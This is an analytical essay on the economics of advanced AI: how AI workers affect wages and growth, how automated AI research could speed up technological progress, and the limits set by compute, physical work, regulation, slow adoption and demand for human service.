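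Yet some firms spend more on AI than on the people who use it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that for the deep learning team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Some heavy users ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month, and Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for 2026 by April. These bills are consistent with the low cost per task, because firms may be running far more tasks than they would have given to people. A deep learning team also needs compute for its experiments, whether people or AI design them. But a firm cannot assume that replacing an employee with AI agents will save money, especially if nobody checks whether the extra tasks were worth doing.

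### Wages when compute can do the same work

The table of AI workers showed wages falling by 44 percent if capital stays fixed and not falling at all if capital keeps pace with the added workers. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where wages would settle in the long run, once compute is abundant and AI can do all work with a finite amount of it. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

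Suppose one more chip adds $30,000 a year to the economy's output, and two chips can do a translator's job. No firm will pay a translator more than $60,000, because it could rent the two chips instead. If translators earned less, firms would compete for them, since each one frees two chips for other work. The wage therefore settles at $60,000. In symbols, total output becomes

Y = A (Q + C)

Here Q is the amount of compute, C is the amount needed to do all the work people do, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. Labour and compute now add together, whereas before AI they multiplied each other's effect. People earn somewhat less than this in jobs that AI could do but does not, because the job is worth less than the compute it would take.

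Output grows with Q, but C is fixed by the number of people and what they can do. Total pay stops rising while the economy keeps expanding, so the labour share falls towards zero. After ordinary immigration, by contrast, wages recover once capital has grown to match the larger workforce, and workers keep about the same share of income.

Workers' share of income can fall without making them poorer. Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce exactly as people did before AI arrived. They could earn their old wages there, so in a competitive market workers as a whole cannot end up with less outside the zone, though some individuals can. The argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone also need land or energy, they have to outbid the AI economy for them.

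Trammell and Korinek describe models in which AI workers and machines multiply but land does not, so landowners end up with almost all income and wages fall towards zero. In Hanson's model, wages also fall, as fast as computer prices and possibly below what a person needs to live. Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and land rents combined would still rise. However, a worker who owns no land would receive none of the rent and could still be worse off.

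This outcome could arrive gradually or suddenly. If AI can already do a task but compute is too scarce to use on it, automation spreads gradually and total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but the software isn't good enough yet, pay for a skill can drop suddenly once AI can do the last task that requires it. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, which suggests that automation will be gradual for work AI can already do.

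### Hammond's objection, and the limits of land, energy and chips

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objects that such results depend on an exact number. In the simplest AK model, the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite within a finite time, which is absurd. He argues that we can learn little about the real economy from a forecast so sensitive to one number.

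This is right about the very long run, but much less of a problem over a few decades. Take an economy that begins by growing 30 percent a year, with a constant saving rate, no wear and tear and no new technology. How fast growth fades depends on the exponent:

| Exponent on capital, AI workers included | Growth once output is 10 times larger | Growth once output is 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
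| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 18% |
| 2/3 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1/3 (capital cannot replace labour) | 0.3% | close to zero |

An exponent of 0.9 gives nearly the same result as 1 until the economy is many times its present size. Only a much lower exponent would prevent a long burst of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth would keep accelerating even with an exponent of 0.68 if AI workers also did research.

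Cunningham complains that Hammond never directly addresses the growth in the supply of labour. Hammond's example of Qatar, which can draw on an almost unlimited supply of migrants, is a partial answer. Hammond argues that each additional migrant adds very little, so employers treat them badly. But total output can still rise a lot even if each extra worker adds little. In the table with capital fixed, wages fall by 44 percent and output more than triples.

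Hammond also argues that more labour and capital make an economy bigger without making its people richer. Migrants from poor countries close over 40 percent of the pay gap as soon as they reach the United States, which suggests that technology and institutions explain much of its wealth. This is a good argument about immigrants, who share in what they help produce, but AI workers don't have to take a share. If they double output and the human population stays the same, output per person doubles too.

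It is less clear whether people would want all the extra output. Hammond gives the example of a pizzeria that gets more efficient the more it bakes, until its customers want no more pizza. Erdil and Besiroglu partly share this worry. They think explosive growth would be much harder if AI workers did not speed up research, because people would mostly be getting more of things that already exist. But they add that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standards of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. Demand is therefore unlikely to run out early, though it might shift towards things that are hard to make more of, such as houses in good locations.

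Land and energy also leave room for a burst of growth, but not a very long one. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, cities and buildings cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years and require building on nearly all the world's farmland and forest. Capturing 1 percent of the sunlight would give people about 11 times the energy they use now. An economy growing 30 percent a year would need all of that energy within about nine years unless it became more efficient.

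Factories and chips could hold growth back sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and once reached about 15 percent, so explosive growth needs only twice the highest rate on record. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base, and that a driver who survives going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds would not survive going from 60 to 600. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

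Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that building compute any faster would require dramatic economic changes. If spending had to double every year, it would reach $32 trillion after five years, about as much as the whole US economy produces now. If the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the same chips would cost about $8 trillion. That is still an enormous sum, but an economy growing as fast as the one in Cunningham's example could afford it. Better software would reduce the cost further, because an improvement that lets each chip run twice as many AI workers doubles the workforce without new chips.

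## AI workers in research and the growth of technology

If someone finds a software improvement that lets each chip run twice as many AI workers, it can run on every chip in the world at the same time. Economists call ideas non-rival, meaning that one firm can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, unlike a loaf of bread, which is gone once a customer eats it. A worker who produces ideas can therefore raise everyone's output, instead of adding only the goods that one worker makes.

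This is why returns to scale can be increasing. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and researchers, its technology ends up about 26 percent better, on an estimate explained below, and its output is about 2.5 times as large. The loop in which AI workers earn the money for more AI workers gives steady growth without research, but with research each doubling of AI workers and machines could raise the growth rate by up to 26 percent, so the next doubling would come sooner.

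For this argument, human-level AI has to match skilled researchers at desk work. Experiments that need hands would still need people or robots.

### How new ideas depend on the number of researchers

The standard equation for the growth of technology is

growth rate of A = θ R^λ / A^β

A is technology, as in the production function, R is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they find less than twice as many because some of them make the same discoveries. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves.

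Technology can grow at a steady rate only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run it grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. If the number of researchers stopped rising, A^β would keep increasing and technology growth would fall towards zero.

There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found in every case that research effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for λ/β from the same paper, for the productivity of the whole US economy. Korinek and colleagues use 0.35, in slightly different units.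 At these values, technology grows at about a third of the rate of research labour.

Each doubling of researchers can go with much more progress in a single field than in the economy as a whole. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times in 40 years, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of density, though a doubling of density is worth far less to the economy than a doubling of productivity. This matters for AI because research on chips and software may benefit far more from extra researchers than the economy-wide figure suggests.

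### Ten times the researchers once, or twice as many every year

Suppose that the research workforce has been growing 3 percent a year and technology 1 percent, which is roughly the American record since the Second World War. The number of researchers then jumps tenfold and resumes growing at 3 percent. Like a very large round of hiring, this raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Technology eventually reaches 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times the level it would otherwise have had. The gain arrives slowly, with technology 49 percent above its old path after ten years and 85 percent after thirty.

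If the research workforce instead doubles every year, technology eventually grows by a factor of 2^(1/3) each year, which is 26 percent. (Expressed as a continuously compounded rate, that is 23 percent.) This is a growth effect, and it lasts as long as the doubling does. Starting from the same position, the two cases look like this:

| | Growth of technology if researchers rise tenfold once | Growth of technology if researchers double every year |
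|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Year 5 | 4.8% | 12% |
| Year 10 | 3.1% | 25% |
| Year 20 | 2.0% | 26% |

The one-time rise gives faster growth for the first three years, so anyone who judged AI by those years alone could easily get the comparison backwards.

No country can double its number of human researchers every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's research workforce, about ten million people, grows by at most 4 percent a year. If Cunningham's first 100 million AI workers all did research, they would be enough for the tenfold jump, and their yearly doubling would then produce the sustained growth.

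In some forecasts, the number of AI researchers grows much faster than that. On the trends of early 2025, AI systems became about ten times more efficient each year, and the compute for running them grew 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the two and conclude that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human effort. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year for a decade. A Google DeepMind report called *From AGI to ASI* describes a scenario in which 1,000 AI copies multiply tenfold every year, reaching 100 million after five years, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article. In the equation, even fivefold growth makes technology improve 71 percent a year. Tenfold growth makes technology 2.2 times better every year, a gain that takes many decades after a single tenfold jump.

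These results are much less reliable than the equation suggests. The ratio of one-third comes from a research workforce that grew about 3 percent a year, and nobody has seen one grow fivefold. A hundred million copies of the same system might have many of the same ideas. Some research also can't be hurried. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for the patients. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in particle physics or drug development.

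### When AI research speeds itself up

So far the number of AI researchers has risen for reasons outside the equation. But AI researchers can work on AI itself. If they make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If A now stands for the quality of AI software, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes θ A^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If λ is 1 and software follows the economy-wide ratio of one-third, β is 3. Each doubling of software quality would then cut its growth rate to a quarter, and an initial burst of progress would fade. If the ratio were 1.2, each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 12 percent, and progress would keep accelerating.

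Most inventions that help their own inventors make further improvements do so with an effect that soon fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox working on the next copier, but the effect on later copiers faded almost at once. The effect could fade with AI too. One generation of AI systems doing research might double the performance of the next, which might then improve the one after it by only 50%.

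For software, however, they cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubles performance, and put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at about 50 percent. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also gives 50 percent for software alone, with 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips and 80 percent for one in which AI helps make more of them. These figures are informed judgements, so the difference between 65 and 80 percent deserves little weight.

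Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who did the mathematical work behind the Forethought piece, also co-wrote the most general treatment so far. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several fields of research, in which progress in one helps the others. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps chip designers. Each field can have diminishing returns by itself and still get enough help from the others to keep accelerating. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

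Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. "Explosive" here means that growth keeps speeding up, whether or not it reaches 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's model has a simpler version of the condition, with only one kind of research. The exponent on machines and AI workers plus the research ratio of 0.32 has to exceed 1, so their threshold for the exponent is 0.68.

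Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy could do that, but the result suggests that growth could accelerate sharply within a few years while people still did nearly all the work outside software. They report that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That is a big condition, and so is the assumption that AI does all software research, including deciding what is worth trying.

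Better AI software also does not necessarily mean more goods. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. A country with AI researchers but no AI workers in its factories, hospitals or building sites would have many ideas that nobody had yet carried out.

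### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

Sanders's objection that researchers have to wait for time on the chips also applies to this loop. How much the wait matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers.

If a lab gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, the effect on research output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. If the formula initially gives them equal weight, output rises about 330-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and 32-fold with an elasticity of 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. At 0.5 it roughly doubles, which is the most it can rise however many researchers the lab adds, and at zero it doesn't rise at all.

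The elasticity of 2.58, which implies that compute is hardly a bottleneck, is one of two estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The other, from a different analysis of the same data, is −0.10. An elasticity of this kind can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute a complete bottleneck.

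They used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the labs responded to changing prices. The same reasoning applies to a bakery. If flour gets cheaper and the bakery spends a larger share of its budget on it, the bakery has found ways to use flour in place of something else. If that share rises when flour gets more expensive, the bakery evidently can't replace it.

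Over those ten years, the price of computing fell dramatically relative to researchers' wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. By the bakery logic, compute was replacing labour, which gives an estimate of 2.58. But the labs' best models also became far larger, and researchers have to test an idea at close to full size to know whether it works on such a model. The price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If price is measured this way, the growing share spent on compute means that labs could not do without experiments, which gives an estimate of roughly zero.

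Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either estimate. If the first version were right, allowing for model size should have made no difference, but it changed the estimate enormously, which counts against 2.58. The second version, however, rests on worse data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments a lab could run never changed, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab and year, and the staff counts include people who do no research.

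The choice between the estimates matters a great deal for a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its own software while the number of chips stays fixed. Such an explosion looks possible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, the number of chips caps research, and progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. If they did, a fixed team of people would produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

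A low elasticity would slow technological growth less if the supply of chips kept growing. Research output would then grow as fast as its scarce input. If the number of experiments doubled every year, so would research output, and technology growth would still approach 26 percent a year. But labs would have to use the new chips to run more experiments instead of larger ones, which they did not do between 2014 and 2024.

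### Why one model finds almost no effect by 2030

Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper in which automated research produces a singularity within six years. He is also the first author of the Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published four months later, in which research has little effect. By 2030, AI raises the stock of ideas by 0.07 percent in that model's modest scenario, 0.20 percent in the substantial one and 0.61 percent in the extreme one, where the stock grows 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67.

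The two results are compatible because research grows very little in the Anthropic Institute model. In any given year, research spending is the same share of national income with or without AI. In the extreme scenario, income is 32 percent higher by 2030, so research input is too. With the elasticity of 0.35, this increase would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but the gain takes decades to build up, and most of the extra research comes near the end of the period.

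A larger rise in research would affect technology much sooner. In the earlier example, if the number of researchers had jumped tenfold in mid-2026, technology would be about 24 percent above its old path by the start of 2030. The delay between research and results therefore only partly explains why the figures are so small. The main reason is that research input rises by a third, while in other forecasts it multiplies several times a year.

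Korinek and colleagues acknowledge their model's omissions. In the model, physical tasks hold research back, and robots make no rapid progress before 2030. New ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI. The scenarios assume how good AI becomes, so any gains from AI improving AI are already included in those assumptions and do not count as an effect of research. Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate as probably a lower bound. It is a good guide to what happens if society keeps spending about the same share of its income on research, but it can't be used to predict whether AI labs will set off a feedback loop.

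### What AI had done for AI research by late 2026

AI labs are the obvious place to look for a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, since they have the best AI systems and strong reasons to use them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People were still involved in most code changes. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

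A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The phrase here means AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors.

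Both statements can be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep progress steady, and AI may have supplied some of the increase. The capability index might have risen more slowly without it. But a chief executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the trend shows no sign that progress had begun to accelerate, so AI at DeepMind had so far played the role that a growing research staff has always played.

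Tests of AI systems as researchers look more like early signs of faster technological progress. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, and the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Opus 5.5 used the compute for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

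This matters for the compute bottleneck because a researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others do from 2.3 has in effect 2.3 times as many chips. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024 and don't distinguish labour by quality, so they could not capture this kind of gain. If the efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would rise 16-fold in a year, but the doubling can't continue for long because some questions need a large experiment, however well designed. Eight tasks are also a small sample, and choosing experiments well is only one part of running a lab.

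In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in what AI models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually guessed too high. This supports the idea of a software loop, since it means that ideas have mattered more than the size of training runs. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That doesn't prove that the elasticity is below 1, because even the most important input can be replaceable at the margin. It does suggest that a lab choosing between a thousand more AI researchers and the chips to test their ideas would not turn down the chips lightly.

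## How tasks that AI does not do limit the gain

A lab with a thousand AI researchers but no chips for their experiments is an extreme case of a common problem. Suppose AI takes over the drawings, permits and accounts at a house-building firm, while people still lay the bricks. The paperwork now costs almost nothing, but the firm can finish only as many houses as its bricklayers can build. The elasticity of substitution between paperwork and bricklaying is below 1, because more paperwork can't make up for a shortage of bricklaying.

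With an elasticity of exactly 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a driver spends an hour on the motorway and an hour in town, making the motorway part instant cuts the trip from two hours to one. This doubles the average speed, which is the most that improving the motorway can do.

To apply this to an economy, divide its tasks into two halves that cost the same in total. Let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts of work done in each half, relative to today. Output relative to today is then

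Y = 1 / (½/X₁ + ½/X₂)

At the start both amounts are 1, so Y is also 1. If AI makes the first half free and unlimited, the term ½/X₁ shrinks to zero and Y rises to 2, so output can at most double.

This assumes that the people who used to do the first half now do nothing. If they all move to the second half and do it as well as the people already there, X₂ doubles too, and output at most quadruples. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes both extremes. By default, people move freely between tasks, and in the alternative each person can do only one task.

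Displaced workers usually do move to other work, but the fourfold gain is optimistic. Automatic switching replaced telephone operators between 1920 and 1940. Alex Imas, who works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay, and that most were underemployed.

### An AI worker compared with a hire

An employer can put a new employee on whichever task is short of people, but an AI that does only paperwork can't lay bricks. The table shows how much this matters in an economy of 100 people, with 50 working on each half of the tasks. It uses the formula above and leaves out machines.

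| Workers added | Output with hires (start = 100) | With AI that does half the tasks, if people can move | With the same AI, if people cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 109 |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 364 | 191 |
| No limit | No limit | 400 | 200 |

As long as people can move between tasks, the first AI workers are worth as much as human hires. For every two AI workers, one person moves to the half of the work that AI doesn't do, so both halves grow equally. Once there are 100 AI workers, nobody is left to move, and any further AI workers add only to work that is already plentiful. If people can't move, an AI worker is worth less than a human hire from the start.

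AI workers can still be a better buy than human hires. If an AI worker costs a tenth of a salary, 1,000 of them cost as much as 100 hires. They raise output to 364, compared with 200 for the hires, if people can move to the tasks that AI does not do. Otherwise, the two options yield about the same output.

### How much the weak links matter

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, contains an early statement of the principle that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this principle in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call essential tasks that are hard to improve "weak links", because a chain can't be stronger than its weakest link.

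Suppose AI does some tasks at no cost and without limit, and nothing else changes. If those tasks make up a share s of all spending, and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. Under one rough assumption, cognitive work that a person could do remotely with a computer is about a third.

| Elasticity | Output if software tasks become free (today = 1) | If all cognitive tasks do | If 95 percent of all tasks do |
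|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. But in this calculation, the workers AI replaces do nothing. If they could all move to the remaining human tasks, with the same machines as before, output would rise by nearly half, and at an elasticity of 0.5 it would double. Few office workers could become electricians at once, but over 20 years many people could train for different jobs.

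The choice of elasticity matters a lot, and the evidence for 0.3 is indirect. One literature review puts the average elasticity between machines and labour at 0.3, and newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate.

They also cite computers as an example. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. This fits an elasticity of substitution below 1 between computers and other inputs, because the price of computing fell faster than its use grew.

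AI may be changing that pattern. Patel pointed out that renting an H100 chip costs more than it did three years ago, even though much better chips are now available. Imas attributed this to new uses for computing. A few years of high chip prices are a reason not to treat the elasticity as fixed, though they don't overturn decades of data.

Jones and Tonetti's history of automation supports a less pessimistic conclusion than their table. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most productivity growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the old tasks would have made little difference, because the tasks people still did would have continued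 to limit output.

The estimate depends on knowing when each task was automated, which nobody recorded. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti's projections continue the same process, with AI also automating research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole business sector, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks,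 which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that these projections assume research will keep working as it has in the past. AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, so ideas might not keep getting harder to find as quickly as before. This is a good objection to the slower projection, but a weaker one to the table, which already assumes that AI does some tasks infinitely well.

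### Work in which one failure spoils the whole

In some jobs, the weakest task limits the quality of the result as well as the quantity. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The idea comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it gets the whole job right only 36 percent of the time.

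Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that AI can still be very useful in jobs that seem to favour people. In their model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

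Suppose an employee spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, the quality of each task rises in proportion to the time spent on it, and the value of the result is the product of the four qualities. An AI can do any of the tasks, but only 80 percent as well as the employee did in ten hours. If it takes over one task, the employee can spend a third more time on each of the other three, and the value of the result is 0.8 × (4/3)³, or 1.9 times what it was. The value is 2.6 times the original with two tasks automated, 2.0 times with three, and 0.4 times with all four.

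Real work doesn't keep improving in proportion to the hours spent on it, so the gains would be smaller than in this example. But the example shows why a firm might profit from an AI that is worse than its staff at everything, and why it might still keep the staff. It also shows how pay can rise, because the employee's remaining tasks matter more once the others take no time. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate job losses because they treat each task separately and add up the risks.

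Automating a single task may also be pointless until AI can do the tasks before or after it. If AI does the first and third steps of a job and a person does the second and fourth, the work changes hands three times. If AI does the first two steps, it changes hands once. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, show that giving AI a step that a person would do better can be worthwhile because it reduces these handoffs. Gains from better AI can then arrive in jumps, since an AI that becomes good enough at the second step may make it worth automating the first two steps together.

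A competent new hire can usually take over a whole job, including the awkward parts between the main tasks. But if an AI handles 18 of the job's 20 steps, a person still has to do the other two, and perhaps check the 18.

### The conditions set by Moll and Imas

Moll and Imas deny that AI is like adding a million new workers. They think double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at the same time: automation spreads fast through the whole economy, people keep spending on what AI makes, somebody buys the extra output and firms invest to produce it, cyber incidents don't destroy much of that output, and AI automates research.

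A million new human workers would need hardly any of this. They could do both messy and well-defined jobs. Firms already know how to employ people, but may have to redesign jobs before they can use AI workers. The new human workers would also spend their wages, so the extra output would come with extra customers, which AI workers would not provide.

The list is a little too strict, because AI doesn't always have to automate research. An economy in which AI workers do all the production, including physical work, can grow very fast without new technology if it invests enough. Fast automation and continued spending matter more, because an economy that lacks either still has bottleneck tasks.

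The writer Martin Ford, quoted in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, argues that an economy based on mass production must decline once automation takes enough jobs, because workers are also the customers. But the wages firms stop paying become someone else's income, usually the owners', so total spending falls only if the owners neither spend nor invest what they gain.

Owners would probably invest much of it. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, warns that this could create a different problem: large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes into investment, so consumers would buy a smaller share, and AI innovation might earn too little from them to continue. But consumers could buy a smaller share of output and still buy more in total. If output rose tenfold while their share fell from 80 to 20 percent, they would buy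 two and a half times as much as before. The warning is more serious if investment rises first and the extra output comes much later.

### Physical work, regulation and slow adoption

Physical work is the largest bottleneck for an AI that can only do desk work. Jones and Tonetti give the examples of rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy. People find walking and seeing easy because these abilities evolved over millions of years, and there has been hardly any time to evolve skill at chess.

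Until factories have built enough robots, an economy with excellent AI software would still have to hire people for physical work such as bricklaying. The usual reply is that human-level AI includes robots by definition. Cunningham and Restrepo both define it this way, and Restrepo counts the energy that machines need as part of the computing needed to run AI. This definition settles what such an AI could do, but factories would still need time to build the robots.

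Even a small share of tasks left to humans can limit the gain. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, if no workers move to the remaining tasks, making 90 percent of tasks free raises output tenfold, and making 95 percent free raises it twentyfold. Because those extra five points add about as much output as the first 90, automating the last tasks could bring a sudden burst of growth, but those tasks may also take the longest. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model AI that learns tasks from data and find that automation always slows down eventually. For example, if the human share of tasks fell in proportion to 1/time, going from 10 percent to 5 would take twice as long as going from 20 to 10. Their model still produces explosive growth once output is also invested in more capital.

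Laws can forbid AI from doing tasks that it could do. If only a licensed doctor may prescribe a drug, a better AI doctor doesn't increase the number of prescriptions. Cunningham replies that if AI could double output every year, rules would have to become tighter and tighter to hold it back, and the rewards for evading them, or for seceding from the country that made them, would become enormous. This is plausible for a rule that holds back a whole economy, but less so for one that protects a single profession, because its members have a lot to lose if the rule is removed and each customer has only a little to gain.

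Slow adoption is the objection with the most historical support. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of all households.

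Cunningham answers that potential output would double every year. If the economy closed only 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, it would grow 3.5 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third, 37 percent in the fourth and 56 percent in the fifth.

But the answer assumes that potential output has no ceiling. If AI can do only half of all tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and workers can move freely, potential output rises to four times today's level and stops there. If the economy closes 3.5 percent of the remaining gap between actual and potential output each year, output grows by about 10 percent in the first year and more slowly every year after that. It takes 20 years to reach two and a half times today's level, an average growth rate of 4.7 percent a year. Slow adoption and bottleneck tasks therefore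 limit growth much more together than either does alone.

A limited gain can also look explosive for a while if it comes quickly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in the GATE model, growth may pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. In the simple formula, automating 30 percent of tasks with free movement allows output to double. If that happened within four years, growth would average 19 percent a year, but automation would then add no further growth unless AI learned more tasks.

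### The wish to be served by people

Some customers would want a person even if an AI did the job perfectly. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a human helped produce them. In the interview with Patel, Imas said this sector includes more than performers such as ballerinas. For example, AI might handle a doctor's insurance forms and calls to drug companies, while patients still paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

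Imas describes an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a print made by a person much more than one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the AI print lost none. Imas concludes that buyers had been paying for a connection with the artist. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for human-made work exists, but an art print is an unusual purchase. Imas says economists don't have the data to tell how many jobs this preference would protect.

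Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, doubted in the same interview that the relational sector would take over the economy. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that automation would soon give people all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, so they would end up spending all their money on singers. But people found many new things to buy, and spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects AI to create new goods in the same way, though he thinks the relational sector could still take over.

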